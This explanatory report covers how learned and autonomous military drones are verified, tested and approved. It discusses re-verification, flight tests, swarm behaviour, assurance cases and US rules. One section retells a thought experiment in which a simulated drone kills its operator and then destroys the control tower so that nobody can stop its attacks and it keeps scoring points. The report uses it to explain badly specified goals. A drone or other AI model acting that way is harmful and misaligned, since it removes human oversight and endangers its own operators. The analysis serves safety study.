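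Diana Spears worked on that problem for software plans. In her interview with Muehlhauser, she described a spacecraft that lands on another planet and sends out rovers. Each machine follows a plan made of states, such as "transmitting data", and actions that move it from one state to another. One property to prove was that a rover never delivers data while the lander is transmitting.

Learning took place in two phases. Before the mission, an evolutionary algorithm started with random plans, altered them and kept those that performed well. Engineers would then verify the best plan and repair it if necessary. During the mission, the machines could alter their plans again. For example, if the lander's plan required confirmation from a rover whose radio had failed, learning might change the plan to use another rover.

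Spears proved that certain kinds of change could never break certain kinds of property, so those changes needed no new check. For other changes, she developed incremental re-verification, which checks only the altered part of the plan and whatever depends on it. In the best case she measured, which was not typical, this was half a billion times faster than checking the whole plan again, even though the plans were tiny by real-world standards.

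The method depends on knowing which parts of a plan a change can affect. In a plan made of separate states and actions, a program can trace the connections. In a neural network, one weight may influence the output for almost every input, as it did in the descent example, so the whole network may need to be re-verified. Spears's results therefore support learning that makes small, visible changes to a plan, but help much less with a network that keeps adjusting its weights in flight.

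### Learned controllers in the air

Reinforcement learning produced the controllers that flew the XQ-58A drone in July 2023. They received the drone's condition, its safety limits and information about outside objects, and commanded roll rate, throttle and load factor (how hard the aircraft pulls up or pushes down). Separate programmes had developed the drone and the controllers before anyone combined them. Bowers and Thomas describe three layers of protection:

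- **Aircraft:** the flight computer cut each command back to a permitted range and switched the learned controller off if the drone passed its speed or height limits.
- **Autonomy software:** the controller had trained to stay within the limits and would also switch itself off if the drone passed them.
- **Test procedures:** the remote pilot could switch the controller off at any time and had to do so if the drone passed a limit. The team also discussed possible unsafe behaviour before the flight.

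After an automatic switch-off, the drone was to level its wings and nose, steady its speed and pass control to the remote pilot. The layers overlapped but were not fully independent. In the control diagram, the learned controller gets its speed and height data from the drone's flight computer, so a wrong airspeed there could stop both automatic switch-offs from working.

The limits on individual commands also did not rule out unsafe combinations. Suppose an aircraft can safely pull five times the force of gravity with its wings steady, but only four times while it is rolling fast. A limiter that checks the pull and the roll separately would allow a pull of five times gravity during a fast roll. Bowers and Thomas judged the three layers effective but imperfect. The design was fixed by the time they did their analysis, so the team had to cover some gaps with extra test procedures, which they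 called heavy-handed.

The X-62A, a modified F-16 with pilots aboard, has flown more demanding manoeuvres under learned controllers. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the programme had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. In September 2023 the aircraft flew mock dogfights against a piloted F-16, and according to DARPA the safety pilots did not have to switch the software off.

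Those flights show that a team can change such software quickly and still fly it with a pilot ready to take over, but they are only weak evidence that it has no hidden behaviour. Even if one unchanged program had made all 21 flights without a problem, it could still have problems on as many as 13 per cent of flights. In fact, an average of about 4,800 lines changed per flight, so no single version flew all 21. The lack of pilot intervention also does not prove that the controllers obeyed every training rule, such as the minimum distance between aircraft, because a pilot may let a brief violation pass.

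### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force is now buying jet drones to fly alongside piloted fighters under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. It wants 500 by 2032 and 1,000 in all (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025. Anduril's YFQ-44A followed that October, and the company emphasised that it was semi-autonomous from the start (Losey, 2025, *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*). Both makers won production contracts in June 2026.

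Anduril's own software, Lattice for Mission Autonomy, ran the YFQ-44A's missions during an exercise at Creech Air Force Base in July 2026, according to Centrum.cz's *Dron Fury amerického letectva odpálil ostrou raketu*. One airman took a few hours to learn to launch and recover the drone, while other team members handled the mission. That month, the aircraft also had its first live-fire test, against a simulated target beyond the line of sight.

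In October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A from the cockpit. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that the pilot gave broad instructions to a single drone and that its software worked out how to carry them out. Singsit (2026), in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, reports that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres or the autonomy software.

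These accounts show what the drones have done, but give no failure rates, test conditions or safety properties that an outsider could check. They also leave unclear how much of the software is learned, since "autonomy" can mean hand-written rules, trained networks or a mixture. News about similar drones can add to the confusion. For instance, Shield AI flew its Hivemind software on a BQM-177A, but according to NextGenDefense this is a Navy target drone used for research, not one of the Air Force's new aircraft.

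The programme lost an aircraft on 6 April 2026, when a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off from a company-owned airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), issued the same day, gave no cause. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), dated 21 May, attributed the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company and the Air Force had reviewed the accident together, and technical authorities had endorsed changes to the software.

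An autopilot needs an accurate figure for the centre of gravity, the point at which the aircraft balances, because it affects how strongly the nose responds to the controls. The published explanation does not give the reason the calculation was wrong. The program may have contained a bad formula, which would be a coding error. Someone may have entered the wrong load. Or a sound formula may have used fuel data from the wrong moment, which could be emergent if every part met its specification. The explanation does not attribute the fault to a learned controller, and the fault went undetected through at least seven months of flying.

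### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story of a learned controller going wrong is the Guardian's report of 1 June 2023 that a drone in a US Air Force simulation had "killed" its operator. The simulated killing never took place. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, traces the story to Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. In Hamilton's account, the drone earned points for destroying air-defence sites, but a human operator could forbid an attack, so the drone killed the operator to keep earning points. After it was told not to do that, it destroyed the control tower the operator used to overrule it.

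Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek denied that the service had run any such simulation. Hamilton then said he had been describing a thought experiment, which the Air Force had never run and would not need to run to see that the outcome was plausible. The story is therefore not evidence of how any real or simulated drone behaves.

It can still illustrate how a badly specified goal goes wrong. Suppose a simulated drone earns ten points for each of ten sites it destroys, and the operator forbids three of the attacks. A drone that obeys earns 70 points, while one that kills the operator first earns 100. If the designers deduct 50 points for killing the operator, obeying earns more. But a drone that destroys the tower instead still earns 100, because the designers set no penalty for that.

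The designers could keep adding deductions, but they would have to anticipate every way of silencing the operator. They would do better to award points only for attacks that the operator has approved, since silencing the operator would then gain nothing. But training would still reward whatever wins approval, which could include describing an ambulance as a missile launcher.

The points affect the controller only during training. Once frozen, it does not collect points in flight or change its behaviour to earn more. It would attack its operator only if training had already produced that behaviour, or something close enough to carry over. Training could produce it only in a simulator where the drone could attack the operator or the tower. If the simulator left both out, testers could run a million missions without a fault and still learn nothing about this danger.

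Wood argues that militaries test weapons to find such behaviour, and that an outcry over every failure would encourage developers to hide failures. His real-world example involves no learning. In February 2007, six F-22 fighters lost their navigation and fuel systems and some of their communication systems as they crossed the International Date Line, apparently because their software could not handle the jump in time. Wood is right that developers should be able to report such failures openly, but openness helps only with failures that occur in tests. A test flight that stayed on one side of the date line would not have revealed this one.

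### How interactions multiply

Each added aircraft can interact with all the others. Four drones form six pairs, ten form 45 and 100 form 4,950. The number of joint states grows much faster. The carrier-landing model has 24 states for one drone, because the drone has 12 combinations of navigation sources and software mode, and the deck is either clear or foul. With two drones sharing the deck, the model has 12² × 2 = 288 states, and with four it has 12⁴ × 2 = 41,472. Message order adds more possibilities. If ten drones each send one message, the messages can arrive in more than 3.6 million orders.

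Identical software can make the interactions worse. Suppose every drone climbs whenever another aircraft at a similar height comes too close. This works when the other aircraft is piloted and holds its height. When two drones meet, both climb at the same rate, remain too close and keep climbing. A test with one drone would never show the problem. The designers could fix it with a rule that the drone with the lower serial number holds its height, but they would first have to think of the encounter.

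Kokar, Singh and Lu studied this kind of group behaviour with a simulation framework, the Emergent Behavior System, described in *Detection and Learning of Unexpected Behaviors of Systems of Dynamical Systems*. The framework represents the drones, their interactions, their surroundings and an outside observer who can change their instructions. A monitoring program calculates measures of the whole group, and a classifier compares the results with definitions of known behaviours.

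In the plume-monitoring task, the framework keeps an "information age" for each square of the area, which is the time since a drone last observed it. Each drone heads for the nearest square with the greatest age. When the only rule about other drones was to keep apart, the total age fell and stayed low. The researchers then added two rules from a well-known computer model of flocking birds, which told each drone to match its neighbours' heading and stay near the middle of the group. Each rule is sensible for some purpose, but together they made the drones bunch up and the total age rise, which worked against the mission.

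To detect bunching automatically, the researchers used ratios, such as one drone's speed divided by another's. If every ratio settles at 1, the drones may be moving as a flock. Ratios also reduce the calculation. Four drones with 12 possible states each have 12⁴ = 20,736 combined states, but the researchers estimate that using ratios reduces this to the order of 12² = 144. Their summary claims a hundredfold reduction in the work of detection and prediction, but in their direct comparison the simplified model needed 14 comparisons instead of 140, a tenfold reduction.

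The framework detected unwanted patterns in simulations of up to four drones, which moved as points on a flat surface. The simulations did not show that a monitor can recognise a pattern nobody has defined. The classifier labels drones as flocking only if they are close together and have similar speeds and headings, and in the classification example the researchers entered the drones' behaviour by hand. The information age is more useful for detecting unexpected behaviour, because it rises whenever the group neglects part of the area, whatever the cause.

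### Starting from what the group must do

AERoS, a method for assuring swarms of robots, makes such group measures the starting point. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, adapted it from guidance on machine learning and illustrated it with robots that store and fetch coats in a public cloakroom. The method has six stages:

1. **Scope.** The team describes the swarm and its surroundings, then lists dangers at the level of the whole group, such as robots blocking an important route.
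2. **Requirements.** It turns the dangers into measurable limits. For example, fewer than 10 per cent of the robots may be standing still outside the delivery area at once, and robots within three metres of a visitor must move at less than 0.25 metres a second. Some limits apply to normal operation and others to operation with faults.
3. **Data.** The team decides which surroundings and faults the tests must cover, and what each robot can sense or learn from its neighbours.
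4. **Design.** It chooses rules for the individual robots that should produce the required group behaviour, and tests them.
5. **Verification.** It checks the result against each requirement by a suitable method. Simulation or physical tests suit a robot with faulty wheels, while a mathematical model of probabilities can show how long robots are likely to stand still.
6. **Deployment.** It records how reality may differ from the tests, then tries the real swarm in a controlled area where people can shut down every robot.

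The team returns to earlier stages when it finds a problem. This order suits emergent behaviour because a limit on the group can be as broad as the fuel invariant. The limit on stationary robots, for example, applies whether a software fault, a dropped coat or a crowd causes the jam. A similar requirement for carrier drones might be that no more than one waves off at a time, which would expose any common cause that made several abort together.

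Abeywickrama and colleagues had a safety engineer review their requirements for a swarm and checked all but one of them in a simulator. The simulator reproduced a laboratory four metres square, while the cloakroom where the swarm is meant to work would serve events with 50 to 10,000 people. They left a worked example of the complete process for later. So they have shown how to write requirements for a swarm, but not that a full-sized swarm would meet them.

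Some of their example limits would be very hard to check. One allows high-speed collisions to increase by less than 0.1 per cent when a tenth of the robots lose communication. If such collisions happen about once a day, measuring the difference to within 0.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, would take about 7.7 million days of operation with the fault and as many without it. A limit on the total number of collisions with the fault present would be easier to test.

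### When people and machines decide at different speeds

A pilot who directs a drone is part of the group too. Larwood and colleagues, of the engineering consultancy Synoptix, describe the person and the machine as each running a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The loops may run at very different speeds, and conflicts can arise where they exchange information. The researchers propose drawing both loops, marking every exchange, asking how each exchange could fail, and tracing the causes and effects through the diagram.

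Their example is an invented assistant for air traffic controllers that recommends where to fit an unexpected arrival into the landing order. If small changes in the data keep altering the recommendation, the controller may have no time to understand it. The controller might then give up on the assistant and ignore good advice, or, under pressure, accept advice without understanding it. The researchers based the example on a real incident in December 2023, when an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a busy controller missed a chance to land it sooner. They have not tested the method in a trial, so it is not yet known whether it helps analysts find problems they would otherwise miss.

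A similar conflict could arise between a fighter pilot and a drone. Suppose the drone revises its plan every half-second and the pilot needs four seconds to read and approve one. By the time the approval arrives, the drone has revised its plan eight times and may carry out a plan the pilot never saw. The designers could number the plans and have the drone accept an approval only for the current one, but then every approval would arrive too late to be valid. Holding each plan for five seconds would give the pilot time to approve it, though the drone would then act on older information.

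Supervising several drones slows the pilot's loop further. Abeywickrama and colleagues' example requirements have one trained person monitor between five and 20 robots, with fewer than five requesting help at once. If each of 20 robots needs help 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, five or more will need help at once about 4 per cent of the time. But drones that share software and a satellite signal are not independent, and if the signal fails, all 20 may need a decision from the pilot in the same second.

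## Combining the evidence and deciding whether to approve

By the time a drone is ready for approval, its engineers may have an STPA, a flight record, thousands of simulated missions, proofs about parts of the software and a runtime monitor. Each depends on assumptions that only another can support, so the engineers have to show how they fit together. The proof about the 24-state landing model, for instance, held only if the crew kept the deck clear. An assurance case is a document that connects the evidence in this way. It contains a claim, the evidence, an argument that leads from the evidence to the claim, and the assumptions under which the argument holds.

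A hundred clean landings support a claim about next year's landings only if next year's ships and weather are similar, and somebody has to state and defend that link. SERC's *Validation Framework for Assuring Adaptive and Learning-Enabled Systems* calls such a link a warrant, a term from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Tate (2019), in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, works backwards from the finished case to the arguments, the evidence, the measurements and the instruments. Engineers who start from whatever flight data they have may find that nobody recorded what the argument needs, such as the age of each message from the ship.

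### A case about a foul deck

Take the claim that an invented carrier drone will not touch down on a foul deck, for one class of ship and for winds below a stated limit. The argument divides each landing at the moment of commitment, after which the drone can no longer climb away in time:

- If the deck is foul before commitment, the drone waves off. A model checker has proved that the software never commits while its stored deck status is "foul", and 3,000 simulated approaches to a foul deck all ended in wave-offs.
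- If the deck is clear at commitment, it stays clear until touchdown. The crew ensures this by keeping everything movable at least 20 metres from the landing area, assuming a top speed of 5 metres a second and four seconds from commitment to touchdown.

Both halves depend on the status stored on the drone matching the real deck. Reviewers now attach three defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step in the case.

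One defeater is that the stored status may be out of date. The designers can have the ship repeat the status every second and have the drone treat anything older than a second as "foul". Testers can check this in the laboratory by cutting the link at every stage of an approach. However, the drone may now commit on a status that is a second old. A vehicle could then have been moving for five seconds by touchdown instead of four, so the crew must keep 25 metres clear. With that change, the team has answered the defeater.

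Another doubt is that the person who reports the deck clear may be wrong. The team can reduce this doubt but not remove it. If observers made no mistakes in 600 drills with a foul deck, the rule of three limits their error rate to about 0.5 per cent. If the deck is foul on one approach in 100, the drone would then land on a foul deck at most about once in 20,000 approaches, provided the drills resemble a long night shift. A second observer would help only if the two do not tend to miss the same things.

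The last defeater is that something may reach the landing area in a way that the argument omits. For example, a parked aircraft whose chains have broken could roll across a tilting deck faster than 5 metres a second. The crew can deal with that example by checking the chains, but the doubt remains however many examples they deal with, because no step in the argument shows that every possibility has been covered. A runtime monitor cannot help either once the drone has committed to landing.

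### Removing reasons for doubt

In eliminative argumentation, confidence in a claim grows as people find reasons to doubt it and remove them. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed the method at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They call these reasons defeaters and divide them into three types. A rebutting defeater is a way the claim could be false, such as the out-of-date status. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence or an assumption, such as the observer's report. An undercutting defeater is a reason the conclusion may not follow even if the evidence is sound, such as the unlisted ways of reaching the deck.

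The result is a count, such as one doubt (or "defeater") eliminated out of three. The method's developers do not treat this count as a probability, and it would make a poor one, because a team could add seven trivial doubts, answer them all and raise its score from one in three to eight in ten without making the drone any safer. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed published methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments and showed that these more elaborate methods could give implausible results. The list of unanswered doubts is probably more useful to an official than any score.

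Nancy Leveson, who proposed STPA, has criticised safety cases for inviting confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod supports her criticism. The patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the Nimrod fleet's safety case should have exposed the danger. The people responsible for the case had assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record was "safe anyway".

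Defenders of assurance cases can reply that the Nimrod case was badly made, and that a written argument at least gives critics something definite to attack. They can add that eliminative argumentation requires authors to look for defeaters, or reasons their argument could be wrong. That should help, but authors who choose their own defeaters can choose easy ones, so a separate team ought to propose them. William Greenwell and colleagues found faulty reasoning in the three real safety arguments they read for a 2006 paper, which suggests that the Nimrod case was not an isolated one. Their finding does not show that eliminative argumentation would have done better. There is little experimental evidence on that question, and no controlled trial appears to have settled it.

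### What software standards require

Much of the evidence in an aircraft's assurance case comes from following a software development standard. The main one for civil aircraft is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011, and military programmes can adopt it too. It requires developers to write down requirements, trace each one to the code and to tests, and, for the most critical software, have someone other than the author check much of the work.

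The standard also requires structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised. Developers write the tests from the requirements, then look for code that those tests missed. Such a gap indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or code that has no purpose. The coverage they need depends on how much harm a failure of the software could do:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
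|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Each condition in a decision, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Each decision, with every possible outcome |
| C | Major | Each statement in the program |
| D | Minor | No structural coverage required |
| E | None | No structural coverage required |

Levels A and B also require the coverage of the levels below them. For example, a rule might order a wave-off if the deck is foul or the data link is lost. Level A requires three tests of this rule, one with neither condition, one with only a foul deck and one with only a lost link. A rule with ten conditions can need as few as 11 tests, compared with 1,024 for every combination. This makes the requirement practical, but no test has to include both a foul deck and a lost link.

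Tests with full code coverage can miss an interaction even in a very small program. Suppose a program allows a drone ten seconds to break off an approach. One line subtracts six seconds in a strong tailwind, and another subtracts six if the drone is heavy. Testers fly a light drone in a strong tailwind and a heavy drone in calm air. These two tests run every line and take both decisions both ways, which meets even the level A coverage requirement, and each test leaves four seconds. With a heavy drone in a strong tailwind, both subtractions would apply and the program would allow minus two seconds.

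Coverage reports can also miss faults that depend on timing. The A330's filter accepted one average without checking it whenever a 1.2-second wait ended. A test with a single brief spike would have run that instruction without causing a failure, and a coverage report would have marked it as exercised. DO-178C requires developers to analyse how software components pass data and control to one another, which should expose some interactions, but this analysis doesn't cover the program's interactions with the ship, the weather or the operator.

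The first operational MQ-25A, the Navy's tanker drone, flew in April 2026. According to Boeing's own account, *How MQ-25A flies safely with no onboard pilot* (2026), software testing began three years earlier on the same type of computer that the aircraft carries. Engineers tested the software by itself, then connected it to real parts such as actuators, and then repeated the tests on the aircraft. They deliberately caused failures of the engine, satellite navigation and the link to the operators. If the drone loses that link, it should return to the airfield it left and land, and engineers triggered this response repeatedly.

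Boeing reports 600,000 lines of flight-safety code, more than 200,000 hours of laboratory tests and more than 1,000 hours of ground tests on the first aircraft. If all the laboratory tests fell within three years, or about 26,300 hours, they would have kept more than seven test rigs running day and night. These figures reflect a great deal of work, but they don't measure its results. Boeing says that tests examined every line of code, but it doesn't report how many faults they found or give coverage figures by DO-178C's measures. It also doesn't say whether engineers deliberately caused several failures at once. The chief engineer said that the team had to consider "all the possible scenarios", which can only mean all those that somebody had listed. The repeated lost-link tests are good evidence about one planned response, as was the X-47B's aborted landing in July 2013.

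### Granting autonomy in steps

An authority can approve some of an aircraft's capabilities before others. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, proposes that the military license autonomous systems much as governments license drivers. A licence would permit specified missions in specified surroundings, and would require enough evidence for that purpose rather than proof beyond all doubt.

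In their example, a reconnaissance drone plans its own routes, but high winds push it off course and make its estimates of its own speed less accurate, so it might hit nearby trees or buildings. Its first licence would cover light winds over flat ground. Later licences would allow either stronger winds or obstacles, and only the last would allow both together. That last step is the important one for emergent behaviour, because safe flights in strong winds alone and among obstacles alone do not show how the two interact.

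Testers would gather evidence by comparing the drone's behaviour with a model of good behaviour, which Tate and colleagues call a normative oracle. It scores how the drone behaves as well as whether the mission succeeds, so a strange turn before a perfect landing would count against the drone. Tate and colleagues expect the oracle to help testers separate acceptable emergent behaviour from unacceptable. They also warn against building such a check into the aircraft without testing it again. On the Boeing 787, a check for misaligned transponder data became part of a routine that handled the misalignment. Nobody set a standard for the new routine or monitored it during tests, so the developers did not know how often the data were misaligned or how long recovery took.

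Tate and colleagues admit that the scheme is incomplete. They found few practical methods for turning licences for separate modules into a licence for the whole system, and emergent behaviour arises where modules interact. According to an appendix in their companion volume, certification would have to be continuous for systems that keep learning.

*Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, a 2020 University of Maryland paper by Costello, Jewell and Xu, applied a related idea to naval aircraft. It studied a UH-1 helicopter whose software chose its own landing spot. NAVAIR must clear new aircraft and software before naval personnel fly them, but had no approved process for software that responds to situations nobody programmed it to handle. Its clearances assume that a qualified pilot will deal with the unexpected, and commanding officers qualify pilots partly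 by coming to trust their judgement.

Costello and colleagues proposed clearing the software only inside a "box" of limits. They took the limits from a checklist used by Navy and Marine Corps helicopter pilots, which covers the size and slope of the landing zone, wind, elevation, escape route and spare engine power. If the helicopter reached a limit, it would revert to known behaviour, much as in the Simplex design.

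The helicopter completed its mission in controlled conditions, but its software lacked a pilot's judgement when it met unexpected types of obstacle, several malfunctions at once or changing surroundings. The tests also explored only part of the box. The team did not evaluate elevation, every landing zone left the helicopter with more than 5 per cent spare power, and none required a complicated escape route. The study therefore gives stronger support to the idea of a box than to those particular limits.

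### What US rules require

The Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires rigorous verification, validation and realistic testing, "including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", but prescribes no method for that analysis and sets no pass mark. The tests have to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt, and that failures are unlikely and limited in their effects.

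These requirements would not have applied to the X-47B, which never carried a weapon. The 2023 version exempts unarmed platforms, as did the version in force during the carrier trials, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). An unarmed MQ-25A is also exempt. The Navy can demand the same analysis for such aircraft, but this directive does not require it.

A weapon that can select and attack targets without further human input generally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the later review, they must confirm that somebody will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, data and use, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not mention the section on testing.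 A drone that attacks only targets a person has selected counts as semi-autonomous, so it does not need the senior review but still has to pass the tests.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) is mainly about machine learning. It lists emergent behaviour among the areas where testing will be critical, and states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. But it describes AI that follows human-written rules, as the X-47B's software did, as "just software", with no unique difficulty in inferring the whole system's behaviour from that of its components. This is defensible if "unique" means different from other software, but Flight 72 shows how difficult that inference can be with other software.

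The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that opaque components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios. It recommends repeated tests that accumulate evidence, and continued validation.

These rules and the organisations behind them are changing. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026. DefenseScoop (2026) describes the resulting order to rewrite Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but there was no public sign of a new version by late October. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions without replacing them.

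The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, has also shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 members of the armed forces and one senior leader. Under the 2023 directive, it judges whether the weapons it oversees have met the testing standards and sets standards for collecting data on those weapons once they are in service.

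On 30 September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Agincourt to prepare for a military command devoted to autonomous warfare. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies a new office for unmanned systems as the body to follow for development testing, and a task force as the body to follow for operational testing, training and deployment. A task force that both tests and deploys drones could quickly feed field experience back into its tests, but it could also have a reason to pass drones it wants to deploy. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority over operational tests.

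### Who accepts the remaining risk

Under the Pentagon's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, engineers grade each hazard by its severity and probability. A programme manager can accept a low or medium risk, but a more senior acquisition official must accept a serious one, and the service's top acquisition official must accept a high one. A representative of the users must also agree to any serious or high risk. Because the probability of a software failure is hard to estimate, engineers grade software by how much control it has over a hazard, and the standard requires more analysis and testing where that control is greater.

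This system covers only the hazards that somebody has listed. Nobody can grade or sign for the risk of a behaviour that nobody has imagined, so whoever approves the aircraft accepts that risk without a record of having done so. An honest assurance case would state the open defeater, so that the official knows the list may be incomplete.

Monitoring drones in service can reveal hidden behaviours, but only slowly if the fleet is small. If a behaviour appears on average once in 10,000 flying hours, four drones that each fly 500 hours a year have about an 18 per cent chance of showing it in their first year. A hundred drones would almost certainly show it in that time, but it would occur about five times unless somebody recognised the first case and grounded the fleet.

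The military may not monitor an AI system after deploying it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether anybody would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. These projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

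Updates also require new evidence. Tate and colleagues describe two efforts, one to make the change and another to license the changed design. An assurance case can reduce the second by showing which arguments relied on the part that changed. For example, if engineers lengthen the committed phase of the invented drone's landing from four seconds to five, the case shows that the crew now needs 30 metres of clear deck instead of 25.

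The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires testers to look for new operating states after a change to the system. If the change affects how the system can move between states, the whole system may need another operational test. This rule is useful because many of the problems in the earlier examples arose during changes of mode. It would not have caught a wrong number inside an existing mode, such as the A330's unchecked average.

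AI tools may soon make updates more frequent. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September 2026, the Pentagon has required its software teams to treat AI-generated code as unverified and to have a person review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Reviewers are more likely to catch a mistake in the new code than a bad interaction with old code they were not asked to read.

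### Approving now or waiting

The argument for fielding an aircraft with known uncertainty starts from the harm that delay can do. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo on weapons and sensors for use against drones. Commanders are to weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using the equipment. If tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim, conditional or time-limited approval while others finish the paperwork. The reasoning is strongest for this kind of equipment, because troops without it may die in a drone attack. It is weaker for a tanker drone that could wait another year to replace an existing piloted tanker.

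Supporters can also point out that nobody could meet a demand for certainty. The A330 carried passengers for years with a dangerous flaw, and a regulator who insisted on proof that no such flaws existed would have to ground every airliner. Similarly, the 2023 directive on weapons defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level, not to zero.

Opponents of approval can reply that the people at risk often have no say in what is acceptable. Human Rights Watch (2023) said the directive did not adequately address the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons or the problem of accountability for them. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Hegseth in a letter how the rewritten directive would prevent friendly fire against US troops. He also warned that an accident might lead other countries to restrict American bases or overflights,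 which would give an enemy a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded system.

Gallego's point about manipulation weakens any approval that rests on failure rates. Even a long test record only estimates how often a behaviour appears in the conditions the aircraft happens to meet. An enemy who wants to cause the behaviour will search for its trigger, and can use it repeatedly once he finds it. If every drone runs the same software, one trigger may work on all of them.

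The better choice depends mostly on the worst thing the aircraft could do and whether anybody could stop it in time. For a few unarmed drones over open sea, with an independent monitor and a crew ready to order a wave-off, a limited approval seems reasonable even if some defeaters remain unresolved. An armed drone that selects its own targets is different, because no height or speed limit would prevent it from attacking the wrong people. Officials can approve such a drone for flight but require a person's consent before it fires. They can also make the approval expire after a set number of flying hours, so the programme must produce its service records before flights continue.
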